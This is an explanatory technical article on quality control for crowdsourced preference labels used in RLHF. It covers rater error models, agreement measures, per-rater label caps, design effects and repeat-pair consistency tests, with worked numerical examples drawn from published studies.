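# Quality control for crowdsourced preference labels

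## Preference labels and the ways a rater can go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains AI systems on people's judgements. A person, called a rater, compares two outputs, such as two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. The developer uses thousands of these labels to train a second model, the reward model, to score any output, and then trains the original system to produce outputs that score highly. Many raters are crowd workers, contractors or volunteers whom the developer never meets.

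Quality control covers the steps a developer takes to keep the labels reliable: capping how many one person gives, showing a pair twice, including pairs with known answers, having experts relabel a sample, and closing accounts. All of these steps are harder because preferences have no answer key. Whether a photograph shows a dog has a right answer, but two people who have both read carefully may prefer different answers, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *How Humans Help LLMs*. A check that treats every disagreement with the majority as a mistake will therefore remove people for their opinions.

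### From a choice to a score

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) describes OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts. In one example, the post is by someone who dreads shopping for a wedding dress without a mother to help and fears crying in front of a future mother-in-law. Summary A mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party, while Summary B mentions only the fear of crying and giving offence. Raters first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, without seeing the post. Then they compared the two and marked on a nine-point scale which was better and how sure they were. The reward model learned only from which summary they preferred.

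Suppose a rater picks A. To learn from that, the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(rater picks A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Only the gap between the scores matters, as with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts how often one player beats the other. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) makes this comparison and applies the method to simulated robots and Atari games.

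If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the formula uses the gap of 0.8 to predict that raters pick A 69% of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, which is 0.37 if the rater picks A and 1.17 if the rater picks B. Training then shifts the scores to make that choice more likely. The change in the gap is proportional to the probability the model gave to the other choice, which is 0.31 after a label for A and 0.69 after a label for B. The surprising label therefore changes the gap more than twice as much as the expected one, which is one reason wrong labels can distort the learned reward.

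Preference datasets contain little that directly corrects a bad label. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a typical output appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to estimate its score from similar outputs. One ranking task can also produce many labels. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI's first widely used instruction-following model, ranked four to nine outputs at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so a rater who rushes through it produces 36 doubtful labels.

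### Who the raters are

Some developers recruit on crowd platforms, where people pick up small tasks from a public listing, as Anthropic did for its 2022 chat assistant. Others use freelance sites and labelling companies. Stiennon and colleagues hired through the freelance site Upwork and two vendors, Scale and Lionbridge, and about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI worked on InstructGPT. Volunteers on public "arena" sites vote between two chatbots' answers. Sun and colleagues cite one such site with more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. The site uses these votes to rank finished models, but they take the same form as training labels.

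Pay varies widely. Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to AI developers, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 and advertises average pay of $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). That average includes experts who draft and grade legal or financial work. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* gives a range of $12 to $25 an hour for entry-level jobs, which include general ranking of AI responses. A contractor interviewed for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* earned $15 an hour, but 12 of his first 48 hours were unpaid training, which took him below the British minimum wage. People still do such work on current systems. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models.

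The form of payment matters as well as the amount. Stiennon and colleagues paid raters by the hour. James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measuring agreement between raters, that a flat rate per item rewards speed and pays careful readers less per hour.

### Five sources of unexpected labels

A label is unexpected when an expert, most other raters or the reward model would choose differently. Such a label can arise in at least five ways.

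A *lapse of attention* is a choice made without judging the pair, as when a rater glances away and presses a key anyway. Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and took three to five seconds per pair. To allow for lapses, the researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random, reasoning that people slip at a steady rate even when one clip is plainly better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that they did not explain the 10% figure, and estimates the share from data.

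A *close call* is a pair so evenly matched that a careful rater could choose either one. For example, four raters chose Summary A of the wedding-dress story and three chose Summary B. Summary A is slightly inaccurate because it says the writer doubts whether to try on dresses, which she never quite says. Summary B is accurate but leaves out most of the story.

A rater with a *fixed habit* uses a shortcut instead of reading, such as always clicking the output on the left or always choosing the longer one. A preference for length is easy to look for but harder to trace to its cause. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) suggests correlating word counts with ratings. When Stiennon and colleagues tested edits that improved a summary while shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the largest reward model they tested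 preferred it only 62.6% of the time. The model was biased towards length, but this comparison cannot show whether hasty raters caused the bias. Raters also take shortcuts because the task is difficult. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe evidence that raters favour assertive answers over factual ones, because checking facts takes outside help.

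In a *deliberate false answer*, the rater reports the opposite of what they think or ignores the question. For example, an arena voter might recognise a favourite company's chatbot by its phrasing and vote for it whatever it writes. Liu and colleagues mention a theoretical model by Hao and Duan in which raters misreport to shift the result towards their own interests. This behaviour is an assumption of the model and isn't based on a documented incident.

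The remaining source is *honest difference of opinion*. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) illustrate disagreement over how much detail an answer should have with an example in which raters split between two answers, one 356 words long and the other 53, to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift.

Only some of these are errors, if an error is a label that differs from the one the same rater would have given with care and in good faith. Deliberately false labels are errors, and so are lapses that lead to the wrong choice. A habit counts as an error when it replaces reading, but a rater who reads both answers and prefers fuller ones is reporting a taste. When two outputs are about equally good, neither choice is wrong. With the scores above, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 31% of careful labels will go to B. Sun and colleagues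 show that one can derive the model's formula by assuming either that each person has fixed views that differ from other people's, or that people agree on the scores but their comparisons involve chance. A good fit therefore does not show whether people disagree with each other or are inconsistent themselves.

Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair, and found opposed preferences on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. They sorted samples of these pairs into ten categories by cause, and concluded that factors such as length, format, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. This is good evidence that raters often had a reason to differ. It is weaker evidence that they were paying attention, because all ten categories describe the prompts and outputs, and none covers raters who did not read them.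 Even the category for errors refers to mistakes in the model's output, which some raters miss or weigh differently.

### A rater who sometimes flips a coin

Liu and colleagues turn lapses into a simple model. On each pair the rater makes a careful judgement with probability η, the effort rate, and otherwise flips a fair coin. Careful judgements follow the ordinary preference probability p, which might come from the Bradley-Terry formula. The chance of a label for A is then

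ηp + (1 − η)/2.

A random answer matches the careful one half the time, so the flip rate ε, the share of labels that end up reversed, is half the share of careless labels: ε = (1 − η)/2, where η is the effort rate. A rater who answers a fifth of the comparisons at random has η = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, and one who answers all of them at random has η = 0 and ε = 0.5. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, which corresponds to η = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, instead reverses simulated raters' labels directly with probability ε.

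For the pair with p = 0.69, a rater with η = 0.8 picks A 65% of the time, compared with 69% for a fully careful rater. When p is exactly 0.5, both pick A half the time, so the label gives no evidence of effort. Effort makes the most difference on lopsided pairs. When everyone who reads the outputs prefers A, the rater with η = 0.8 still picks B 10% of the time.

Another common model of imperfect raters multiplies the score gap between two outputs by a "rationality" coefficient β. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that a rater with a high β nearly always finds the better output, while one with a β of zero chooses at random. For any β above zero, mistakes become vanishingly rare once the gap is wide enough, whereas in the coin-flip model they persist however wide the gap is. The β model therefore suits raters who find fine distinctions hard, but the coin-flip model is a better fit for those who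 sometimes choose without looking.

The coin-flip model is deliberately crude. It assumes a rater has the same effort rate on every pair, regardless of difficulty, though Kaufmann and colleagues list fatigue and boredom among the things that change effort over a session. It leaves out raters who habitually choose the left-hand option or deliberately give false labels. It represents minority tastes only through p, the split in the whole population, so a rater who consistently holds a minority taste may look careless when compared with the majority.

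### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

The most familiar measure of label quality is inter-rater agreement, the share of pairs on which two raters make the same choice. But raters can agree without judging the outputs. Two raters who flip coins will agree on about half of all pairs, and two who both favor longer outputs will agree more often than that, even if they don't read them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. James gives the formula as κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where each rater's overall tendencies determine the chance term. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the invented example below, there are two teams of two raters, and each team labels 100 pairs. When teammates disagree, each rater prefers the first response in half of the cases.

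| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose the longer output | 38 | 72 |
| Both chose the shorter output | 38 | 4 |
| Raters split | 24 | 24 |
| Raw agreement | 76% | 76% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 73% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.11 |

Each rater in Team 2 chose the longer output in 84 of the 100 pairs, so chance would produce agreement on 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, of them. Chance could therefore account for most of the team's agreement. However, kappa doesn't show why the raters favored longer outputs, which may really have been better in most of these pairs. Kappa is known to fall when one answer dominates, and it also depends on how the analyst codes the choices. If the analyst recorded the same choices as "left" and "right", with the sides assigned at random, Team 2's labels would show chance agreement near 50% and a kappa close to Team 1's.

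The early language-model projects mostly published raw agreement rates. In the first, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) asked raters to choose the best of four summaries, and researchers and raters agreed only 38% of the time. Kaufmann and colleagues report that researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues responded with closer training, a shared chat room and regular feedback. The last column below uses Bennett's S, which James also describes. It is a simpler correction than kappa and assumes that every option is equally likely.

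| Project and comparison | Options | Raw agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2019: researcher and rater | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Summaries, 2020: researcher and rater | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Summaries, 2020: two researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Summaries, 2020: two raters | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| InstructGPT, 2022: two training raters | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT, 2022: two held-out raters | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |

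The researchers in the 2020 project knew the task thoroughly but still disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. Their agreement ranged from roughly 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% on pairs they had discussed. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues screened the training raters, partly for agreement with researchers' rankings. Held-out raters from the same vendors, who took no screening test and supplied no training data, nevertheless agreed with each other more than the training raters did.

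An agreement rate such as 73% cannot show whether raters did good work, because careful and careless raters can both produce it. Under the coin-flip model, two raters with the same effort rate η agree on a pair with probability 1/2 + 2η²(p − 1/2)². Fully careful raters (η = 1) would be expected to agree 73% of the time on pairs where 84% of people prefer the same output (p = 0.84). Raters who flip a coin on about a third of their work would be expected to agree just as often if every pair had an obvious answer (p = 1).

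High agreement can also be misleading. James warns that tight deadlines push people towards superficial judgements, which may raise agreement for the wrong reasons, and that even consistent raters may be applying a biased or oversimplified guideline.

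## Limits on how many labels one person may give

A label cap limits how many labels, or what share of a dataset, one rater can contribute. The developer only has to count labels, without judging whether they are right, so a cap does not single out people with minority tastes. It limits both the damage from a careless rater who works fast and the influence of a careful rater whose tastes are unusual. However, the developer also has to turn away work from people who may be very good at the task.

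### Lifetime, daily and share caps

A lifetime cap limits the total number of labels one person may give. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) used one for a web app in which volunteers typed a prompt, saw two generated images and clicked the better one. The researchers limited each user to 1,000 interactions and raised the limit periodically. If every interaction produced a label, a user at the original limit could supply at most 0.17% of the 583,747 examples in the training set. A cap works only if people cannot easily open new accounts. The app required a Gmail or Discord login, and the researchers banned users who judged unreasonably fast or ran several copies of the app at once.

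A daily cap limits how quickly one person can add labels. In *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk which of two objects, such as neckties, floor tiles or flags, was more like a third. Each task contained 50 comparisons and took about two minutes, so one person could submit 1,500 answers in an hour, and someone who clicked without looking could submit more. Many early answers looked random, and a small number of people had given the vast majority of those. The researchers then capped the number of tasks a person could do in a day, but did not publish the cap. They also admitted only workers with good approval records and mixed in questions with near-certain answers, so the effect of the daily cap alone is unknown.

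A share cap limits the fraction of the work that one person can do. For *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation*, Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues (2024) hired Mechanical Turk workers to classify tweets, for example by whether they were about content moderation. The researchers let no worker label more than 20% of the tweets in a task, to prevent any individual from having undue influence on the results. Two different workers labelled each tweet, so a worker who reached the limit would have given only 10% of the labels. Developers who collect several labels per pair therefore need to specify whether their cap counts pairs or labels.

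Each kind of cap has a weakness. A lifetime cap of 1,000 labels is strict for a dataset of a million labels but nearly useless for one of 2,000, where one person could give half. A share cap scales with the dataset, but the developer has to estimate the final size in advance. A daily cap doesn't limit the total, so a person who works every day for months can still dominate the dataset. But it slows careless raters, which gives the developer time to check their work before they label much.

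### How concentrated labels become

For its 2022 chat assistant, Anthropic paid crowd workers to talk with a language model and choose the better of two replies at each turn. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers assessed these workers on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, rather than on the quality of their labels, and kept working with those who did well. They expected good writers to be better judges, and writing was easier to check.

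When the researchers later labelled about 320 test examples themselves, they agreed with the crowd workers about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project. Carelessness among Anthropic's workers may not explain the gap, since open-ended conversations may be harder to compare than summaries, and the researchers suspected that their sample was poor. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that good writers make good raters, and a mistake in choosing those 20 people would have affected most of the dataset.

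Meta spread the work far more widely for Community Alignment, a dataset it collected in 2025. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,603 raters in five countries took part. The median rater completed 26 conversations, containing 67 comparisons, and the busiest completed 249 conversations. Each conversation had two to four turns with one comparison per turn, so the busiest rater made at most 996 of the 233,319 comparisons, or 0.4%.

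The researchers list practice tasks, attention tests and audits of written explanations among their quality checks, but not a cap on labels per person. The even spread probably came from broad recruitment, which can make a cap unnecessary. They wanted raters who resembled each country's AI users in age, gender, education and ethnicity, and ran a second round of collection to reach groups the first had missed.

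The table compares these datasets with PRISM, an earlier collection of conversations in which people from many backgrounds rated chatbots. The counts for Anthropic and PRISM come from Zhang and colleagues' comparison of preference datasets.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Average per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 169,352 | 115 | 1,473 |
| Pick-a-Pic training set | 583,747 | 4,375 | 133 |
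| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 65 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 18 |

The average number of labels per rater can be low even when a few people give very many. A better summary is the effective number of raters, 1/Σs², where s is each rater's share of the labels and the sum is over all raters. Σs² is the chance that two labels drawn at random come from the same person. If 100 people contribute equally, the sum is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, and the effective number is 100.

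Suppose that 20 people each give 4% of the labels and 95 others split the remaining 20% equally, which is close to the figures for Anthropic. The busiest 20 add 20 × 0.04² = 0.032 to the sum of squared shares, and the other 95 add only 0.0004. The effective number is therefore about 31, although 115 people took part. If the busiest 20 had unequal shares, as they probably did, the number would be lower.

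If nobody gives more than a fraction c of the labels, the effective number of raters is at least 1/c. Alizadeh and colleagues allowed each worker to give up to 10% of the labels, which guarantees an effective number of only 10. In Community Alignment, the busiest rater gave at most 0.4% of the labels, so the effective number is at least 230.

### Learning the rater instead of the task

When a few people write most of a dataset, a model trained on it may learn their habits instead of the task. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested for this in three datasets written by crowd workers. OpenBookQA contains 5,457 science questions by 84 people, and CommonsenseQA contains 11,096 everyday questions by 132 people. For MNLI, 380 people wrote about 400,000 sentences that each followed from a given sentence, contradicted it or did neither. Five people wrote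 about 70% of CommonsenseQA, so its effective number of writers was at most about 10.

The researchers trained BERT, a language model, with and without an identifier for each example's writer. Adding the identifier raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, though the CommonsenseQA gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). BERT could also often identify prolific writers from the text alone. Its F1 scores, where 1 means no missed or mistaken identifications, were 0.76 to 0.91 for the top five CommonsenseQA writers but below 0.5 for the top MNLI writers.

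The most important experiment tested BERT on examples by writers whose work was not in its training data. The researchers compared its accuracy on these examples with its accuracy on a random sample of the same size. When they held out groups of five less prolific writers, accuracy on OpenBookQA was lower every time, by 12 to 23 percentage points. On the other two datasets it was lower in about half the cases, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI.

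Some people may write harder questions, which would also lower accuracy. To check, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's examples from the test set into the training set. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so difficulty was not the main cause of the lower accuracy. Accuracy barely changed in MNLI, perhaps because MNLI is much larger and less dependent on a few people. They recommend testing models on examples from people who contributed nothing to the training data.

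These workers wrote whole sentences, which give a model much more personal style to recognise than the choices between two outputs that many preference raters make. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) provide newer evidence from preference labels in *BA-DPO*. They trained chatbots on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 raters gave 30,847 labels, with four people judging each comparison. They used direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference labels without a separate reward model. The raters tended to choose longer answers, and training made a small chatbot's answers 96 tokens (word pieces) longer on average and a larger one's 68 tokens longer.

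The researchers then corrected for the raters' preference for length in two ways. One correction used a single estimate of that preference for the whole group, while the other also estimated how far each rater departed from it. The group correction removed 45% of the extra length in the small model and 50% in the larger one. The individual correction removed 51% and 46%, so estimating each rater's preference made no clear difference to the chatbot.

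Ferrara and colleagues explain this result with a short proof. A chatbot receives the prompt but not the rater's identity, so it cannot represent that one particular rater likes long answers. It can learn only the overall leaning of the labels. Prolific raters affect that leaning more, and a cap reduces their effect. But no cap will remove a preference that most raters share, and most raters here seem to have preferred long answers.

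The proof assumes the prompt does not reveal who the rater is. That is reasonable when four people judge each comparison. In Anthropic's project, however, the workers wrote their own side of every conversation. Geva and colleagues' results suggest a model could recognise a prolific worker's writing. A reward model might then learn that worker's tastes and apply them to any user who writes similarly.

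To test for this, a developer could exclude some raters from the training data and measure how well the reward model predicts their choices. The MultiPref experiment's held-out labels came from the same 227 people as its training labels, so it did not run this test. Kirstain and colleagues came closer by drawing each of their 1,000 validation and test prompts from a different user, which stops a few busy people from dominating the score. But they excluded only those prompts from the training data, which could still include the same users' choices on other prompts.

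### What another label from the same person is worth

Concentration also makes a dataset less informative than its size suggests. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the Kish design effect. If each rater gives m labels, and ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same rater, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the number of independent labels that would be equally informative. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply this formula to groups of raters who share an employer and working conditions, but it works equally well for labels from one person.

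Suppose a developer wants to learn how much people value longer answers. Raters choose the longer answer half the time on average, but individual rates have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, so one rater might choose it 43% of the time and another 57%. The correlation ρ is the variance between raters divided by the total variance of the labels, or 0.07² / (0.5 × 0.5), which is about 0.02. The table shows the effective sample size of 10,000 labels for this ρ, assuming that each rater gives the same number of labels and that different raters' labels are independent.

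| Labels per rater | Raters | Design effect | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 10.98 | about 910 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.98 | about 3,360 |
| 50 | 200 | 1.98 | about 5,050 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.18 | about 8,470 |

Asking the same 20 people for another 10,000 labels would raise the equivalent number of independent labels only from about 910 to 950. That number would never pass 1,000, the number of raters divided by ρ, however many labels they gave. Getting the second 10,000 labels from 20 new people would double the equivalent number to about 1,820.

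These results depend heavily on ρ, and 0.02 is an assumption. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters who work under shared conditions. The correlation also depends on what the developer wants to learn. When one answer is plainly wrong, nearly all careful raters choose the other, so it matters little who the raters are. Raters differ more over length, tone or politics, so a cap is more useful for those judgments.

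Capping each person's labels does not help if their colleagues make similar choices. In one illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation within each group is 0.1. Even with one label each, they provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. To avoid this, a developer would need to recruit through several companies or regions.

### Training costs, practice and fatigue

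Tighter caps require more raters, and every new rater needs training. Community Alignment's raters each completed ten practice tasks before the main collection. If Meta had capped them at ten conversations each, they would have spent about as much effort on practice as on usable work. A tight cap also gives the developer less evidence of each rater's reliability.

The design effect can help a developer balance these costs. If training one person costs as much as t labels, the developer can get a given amount of information most cheaply by collecting about √(t(1 − ρ)/ρ) labels from each rater. With ρ = 0.02 and training that costs as much as 50 labels, the best number is about 50 per rater. Collecting 500 per rater would be cheapest only if training cost as much as roughly 5,100 labels. The formula assumes that the quality of a rater's labels stays constant as they give more of them.

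Practised raters may do better. In *Microtask Crowdsourcing for Disease Mention Annotation in PubMed Abstracts*, Good, Nanis and Su (2014) paid 145 workers to highlight disease names in summaries of medical papers. They compared the work with experts' answers using the F score, which accounts for both missed diseases and false finds. The average was 0.764 for all workers and 0.791 for those who completed at least 100 summaries, so a cap of 100 would have restricted the more accurate group.

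That comparison does not show that practice caused the improvement, because people who were good at the task may have been more willing to continue. Good and colleagues also describe the correlation between quantity and quality as weak. The workers received feedback based on the experts' answers, which a preference rater rarely gets. Training cost only 30 cents per person and made up less than 8% of the total cost of $573.60.

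In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people, including psychologists, parents and teenagers, identified persuasion techniques in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others, then the original 30 again. The average time per dialogue fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes. Agreement among the experts rose slightly, from 0.383 to 0.405 on a chance-corrected measure, but agreement among the non-experts did not improve.

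Language models also learned slightly more from the later labels. When the researchers gave a model 30 labelled dialogues as examples, the overlap between its answers and the group's labels on other dialogues was 0.521 with the early labels and 0.536 with the later ones. The gains are small, and familiarity with the repeated dialogues could explain some of them. People can also learn from definitions how to recognise a persuasion technique. It is less obvious that they can get better at having a preference, though practice may help raters notice factual errors or follow instructions.

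A rater's work can also change with experience. Anthropic's researchers thought that the quality of their crowd workers had probably improved during the project. But they had discouraged repetition, and suspected that experienced workers had moved towards more unusual conversations. A developer who relies on experienced workers may therefore get more careful labels, but for requests that are less typical.

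There is less evidence on fatigue. In the persuasion study, Markiewicz and colleagues used a standard questionnaire to measure how demanding people found the work. The average score rose from 50.8 after the first round to 60.6 after the last, with higher ratings for mental demand, effort and frustration. The researchers suggest that people had become more aware of their own mistakes, but tiredness could also explain the scores. The later labels were no worse for training models.

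Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that prolonged stress could shift raters' preferences towards answers that offer immediate comfort. Most of the evidence they cite on strain comes from content moderators, who see violent and abusive material. A developer who records who gave each label and when could test for this shift by checking whether raters' choices change during a session, after allowing for changes in topic, model or instructions. If they do, a limit on daily work or session length would be a better remedy than a lifetime cap, because raters could rest and still build up experience.

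## Showing the same pair twice, and other tests of self-consistency

A label cap limits the harm a careless rater can do, but it does not show who is careless. One way to find out is to show raters the same pair again later and check whether they make the same choice. A rater's repeat agreement is the share of repeated pairs on which they do. Because the test compares raters only with themselves, a person with unusual tastes can pass it as easily as anyone else.

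When one person labels the same pair twice and chooses differently, a difference of opinion between people cannot be the reason. Redundancy, which means having several people label the same pair, cannot rule out that explanation, because when two people choose differently, one of them may have been careless or they may simply disagree.

Researchers seldom run the test. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched the main archive of papers on language processing and found 56, out of more than 80,000, that reported how often people agreed with themselves. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that many papers in the archive did not need such a measure, but 56 is still very low.

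### Running a repeat test

Liu and colleagues describe the basic procedure, in which the developer picks random pairs from a rater's workload, adds a second copy of each, and counts how many of the repeated choices match. Several details affect what a match means.

The developer must first decide which pairs to repeat. A random selection represents the rater's work fairly, but it includes close calls on which a careful person might well change their mind. Pairs with an obvious winner expose carelessness better, but the developer needs a way to identify them. Every rater should get the same mix of easy and hard pairs, because otherwise those who receive harder pairs will look less careful.

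The developer must also decide how long to wait before the second showing, because a rater who sees the pair again too soon can answer from memory. Most of the 56 papers appear to have repeated items within a single session, and 15 included too little information to tell. Abercrombie and colleagues found two experiments that varied the gap. In one, by Li and colleagues, people matched the words of a sentence to the words of its translation, and consistency fell steadily as the gap grew from one week to two weeks to a month. In the other, Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected ratings on a scale and found more inconsistency as the gap grew from a few minutes to a few days.

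A gap of two weeks may be long enough to keep annotators from simply repeating an answer they remember. In an experiment reported in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), bilingual crowd workers judged whether 96 short texts were hateful, then judged them again two to eight weeks later. Half of the texts came back in the other language, German instead of English or the reverse. Workers gave the same answer 72.3% of the time when the language stayed the same and 76.9% of the time when it changed, whereas remembering the wording should have made them more consistent in the same language. Consistency also did not decline further between two and eight weeks, although there were few data points.

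When the wait between rounds is long, some workers drop out. Of the 30 crowd workers who began the first task in *Consistency is Key*, only 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks. Those who return may also be more conscientious, which would make the whole group look better than it is.

Swapping the two sides on the second showing helps reveal raters who habitually choose one side. A rater who always clicks the left-hand output will pick the same output on every repeat if the sides stay the same, and on none if the developer swaps them. A rater who chooses at random will pick the same output about half the time either way. A score far below 50% on swapped pairs suggests a side habit. If the developer instead randomizes the sides each time, the rater who always clicks left will also score about 50%, and the developer can't distinguish the two raters by this score alone.

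The screen should not show the rater's first answer or mark the pair as a repeat. A rater who recognises a test may take more care over it than over the rest of the work.

More repeats give a more precise result. If a rater's true repeat agreement is 90%, the figure measured from 25 repeats will usually fall within about 12 percentage points of the truth. The margin is about 6 points with 100 repeats and about 3 with 400. For a rater who labels 1,000 pairs a week, the workload Liu and colleagues use as an example, 100 repeats add 10% to the work. Many raters label far fewer. The median person in Meta's Community Alignment project made 67 comparisons in total, too few for repeats to measure that person's reliability with any precision. The developer could only pool repeats across raters and measure the group's reliability.

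### From repeat agreement to an effort rate

Liu and colleagues extend their coin-flip model to repeats by assuming that a rater is either careful on both showings of a pair or careless on both. They also allow a careful rater's two answers to differ, with probability δ/2. Careful raters therefore always repeat their choice when δ = 0, and repeat it only half the time, as a coin-flipper would, when δ = 1.

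A pair can therefore go one of two ways. With probability η, the effort rate, the rater is careful, and the answers match with probability 1 − δ/2. With probability 1 − η the rater is careless, and the answers match half the time. Adding the two gives

repeat agreement = η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

A rater with η = 0.8 who never wavers should match on 90% of repeats. If δ is 0.2, the same rater should match on 82%.

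To get from a measured rate back to effort, the developer rearranges the formula:

η = (2 × repeat agreement − 1) / (1 − δ).

To do this, the developer needs a value for δ, and cannot get one from the repeats alone. A developer who assumes that δ is zero when it is 0.2 will see a fully careful rater match 90% of the time and conclude that the person guesses on a fifth of the work. One way to estimate δ is to run the same test on people known to be careful, such as the researchers. Wavering also makes each repeat less informative. Liu and colleagues show that the error in any estimate of η shrinks no faster than 1/((1 − δ)√n), where n is the number of repeats, so at a δ of 0.5 the developer needs about four times as many repeats as with no wavering.

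### Lapses that strike each showing separately

The assumption that a rater is either careful both times a pair is shown or careless both times fits raters who skip every long answer or guess whenever the topic is computer code. It does not fit raters whose attention drifts for a few seconds now and then, because they are unlikely to lapse on the same pair twice, particularly if the showings are days apart.

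If lapses strike each showing independently, the rater is careful both times with probability η². In every other case at least one answer is a coin flip, so the two match half the time. The formula becomes

repeat agreement = 1/2 + η²(1 − δ)/2.

With η = 0.8 and no wavering, the rater is careful both times on 64% of pairs and gives the same answer on all of them. The rater also gives the same answer twice on half of the remaining 36%, so the total agreement is 82%. The table compares the two versions for clear pairs, where δ = 0.

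| Effort rate η | One state covers both showings | Independent lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 90.5% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

A developer who measures 82% and uses the original formula will get an effort rate of 0.64, which nearly doubles the share of work on which the rater seems to have guessed. For most raters, the truth probably lies between the two columns. The first column is likely to be closer if the mismatches cluster on long or technical pairs, and the second if they are scattered over all kinds of pairs.

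### Close calls look like carelessness

Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small, because a careful rater should usually reach the same view twice. This may not hold when the two answers are close in quality. If a careful rater finds them nearly equal and would choose the first one 70% of the time, the chance of making the same choice twice is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. In the notation above, δ is 0.84.

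More generally, if a careful rater picks a given output with probability q each time, then δ = 4q(1 − q). Putting this into the formula for independent lapses gives

repeat agreement = 1/2 + 2η²(q − 1/2)².

This has the same form as the formula for agreement between two different raters, except that q describes one person's leanings and p described the whole population's. Suppose 69% of careful labels on a pair favour A. If 69% of people always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, every careful rater will give the same answer on a repeat. If instead each person is torn and picks A 69% of the time, careful raters will give the same answer only 57% of the time. In both cases, two different careful raters would agree 57% of the time. Repeats can therefore separate differences between people from indecision within each person, which the fit of the Bradley-Terry model cannot do.

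The same reasoning limits Liu and colleagues' argument that a developer usually learns more about a rater, per pair checked, from repeats than from comparing the rater's labels with an expert's. They reason that people agree with themselves more than with an expert. That is true if people mostly have settled tastes that differ, but the advantage disappears if the split on a pair comes from everyone being torn.

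Close calls make it harder for a developer to judge an individual rater, because repeat agreement alone can't distinguish a careful rater who sees many of them from an inattentive one. A fully careful rater whose repeats are half clear pairs and half pairs with a 70–30 leaning has an expected repeat agreement of 79%. A rater who sees only clear pairs, but loses attention on 24% of showings, would also score 79%.

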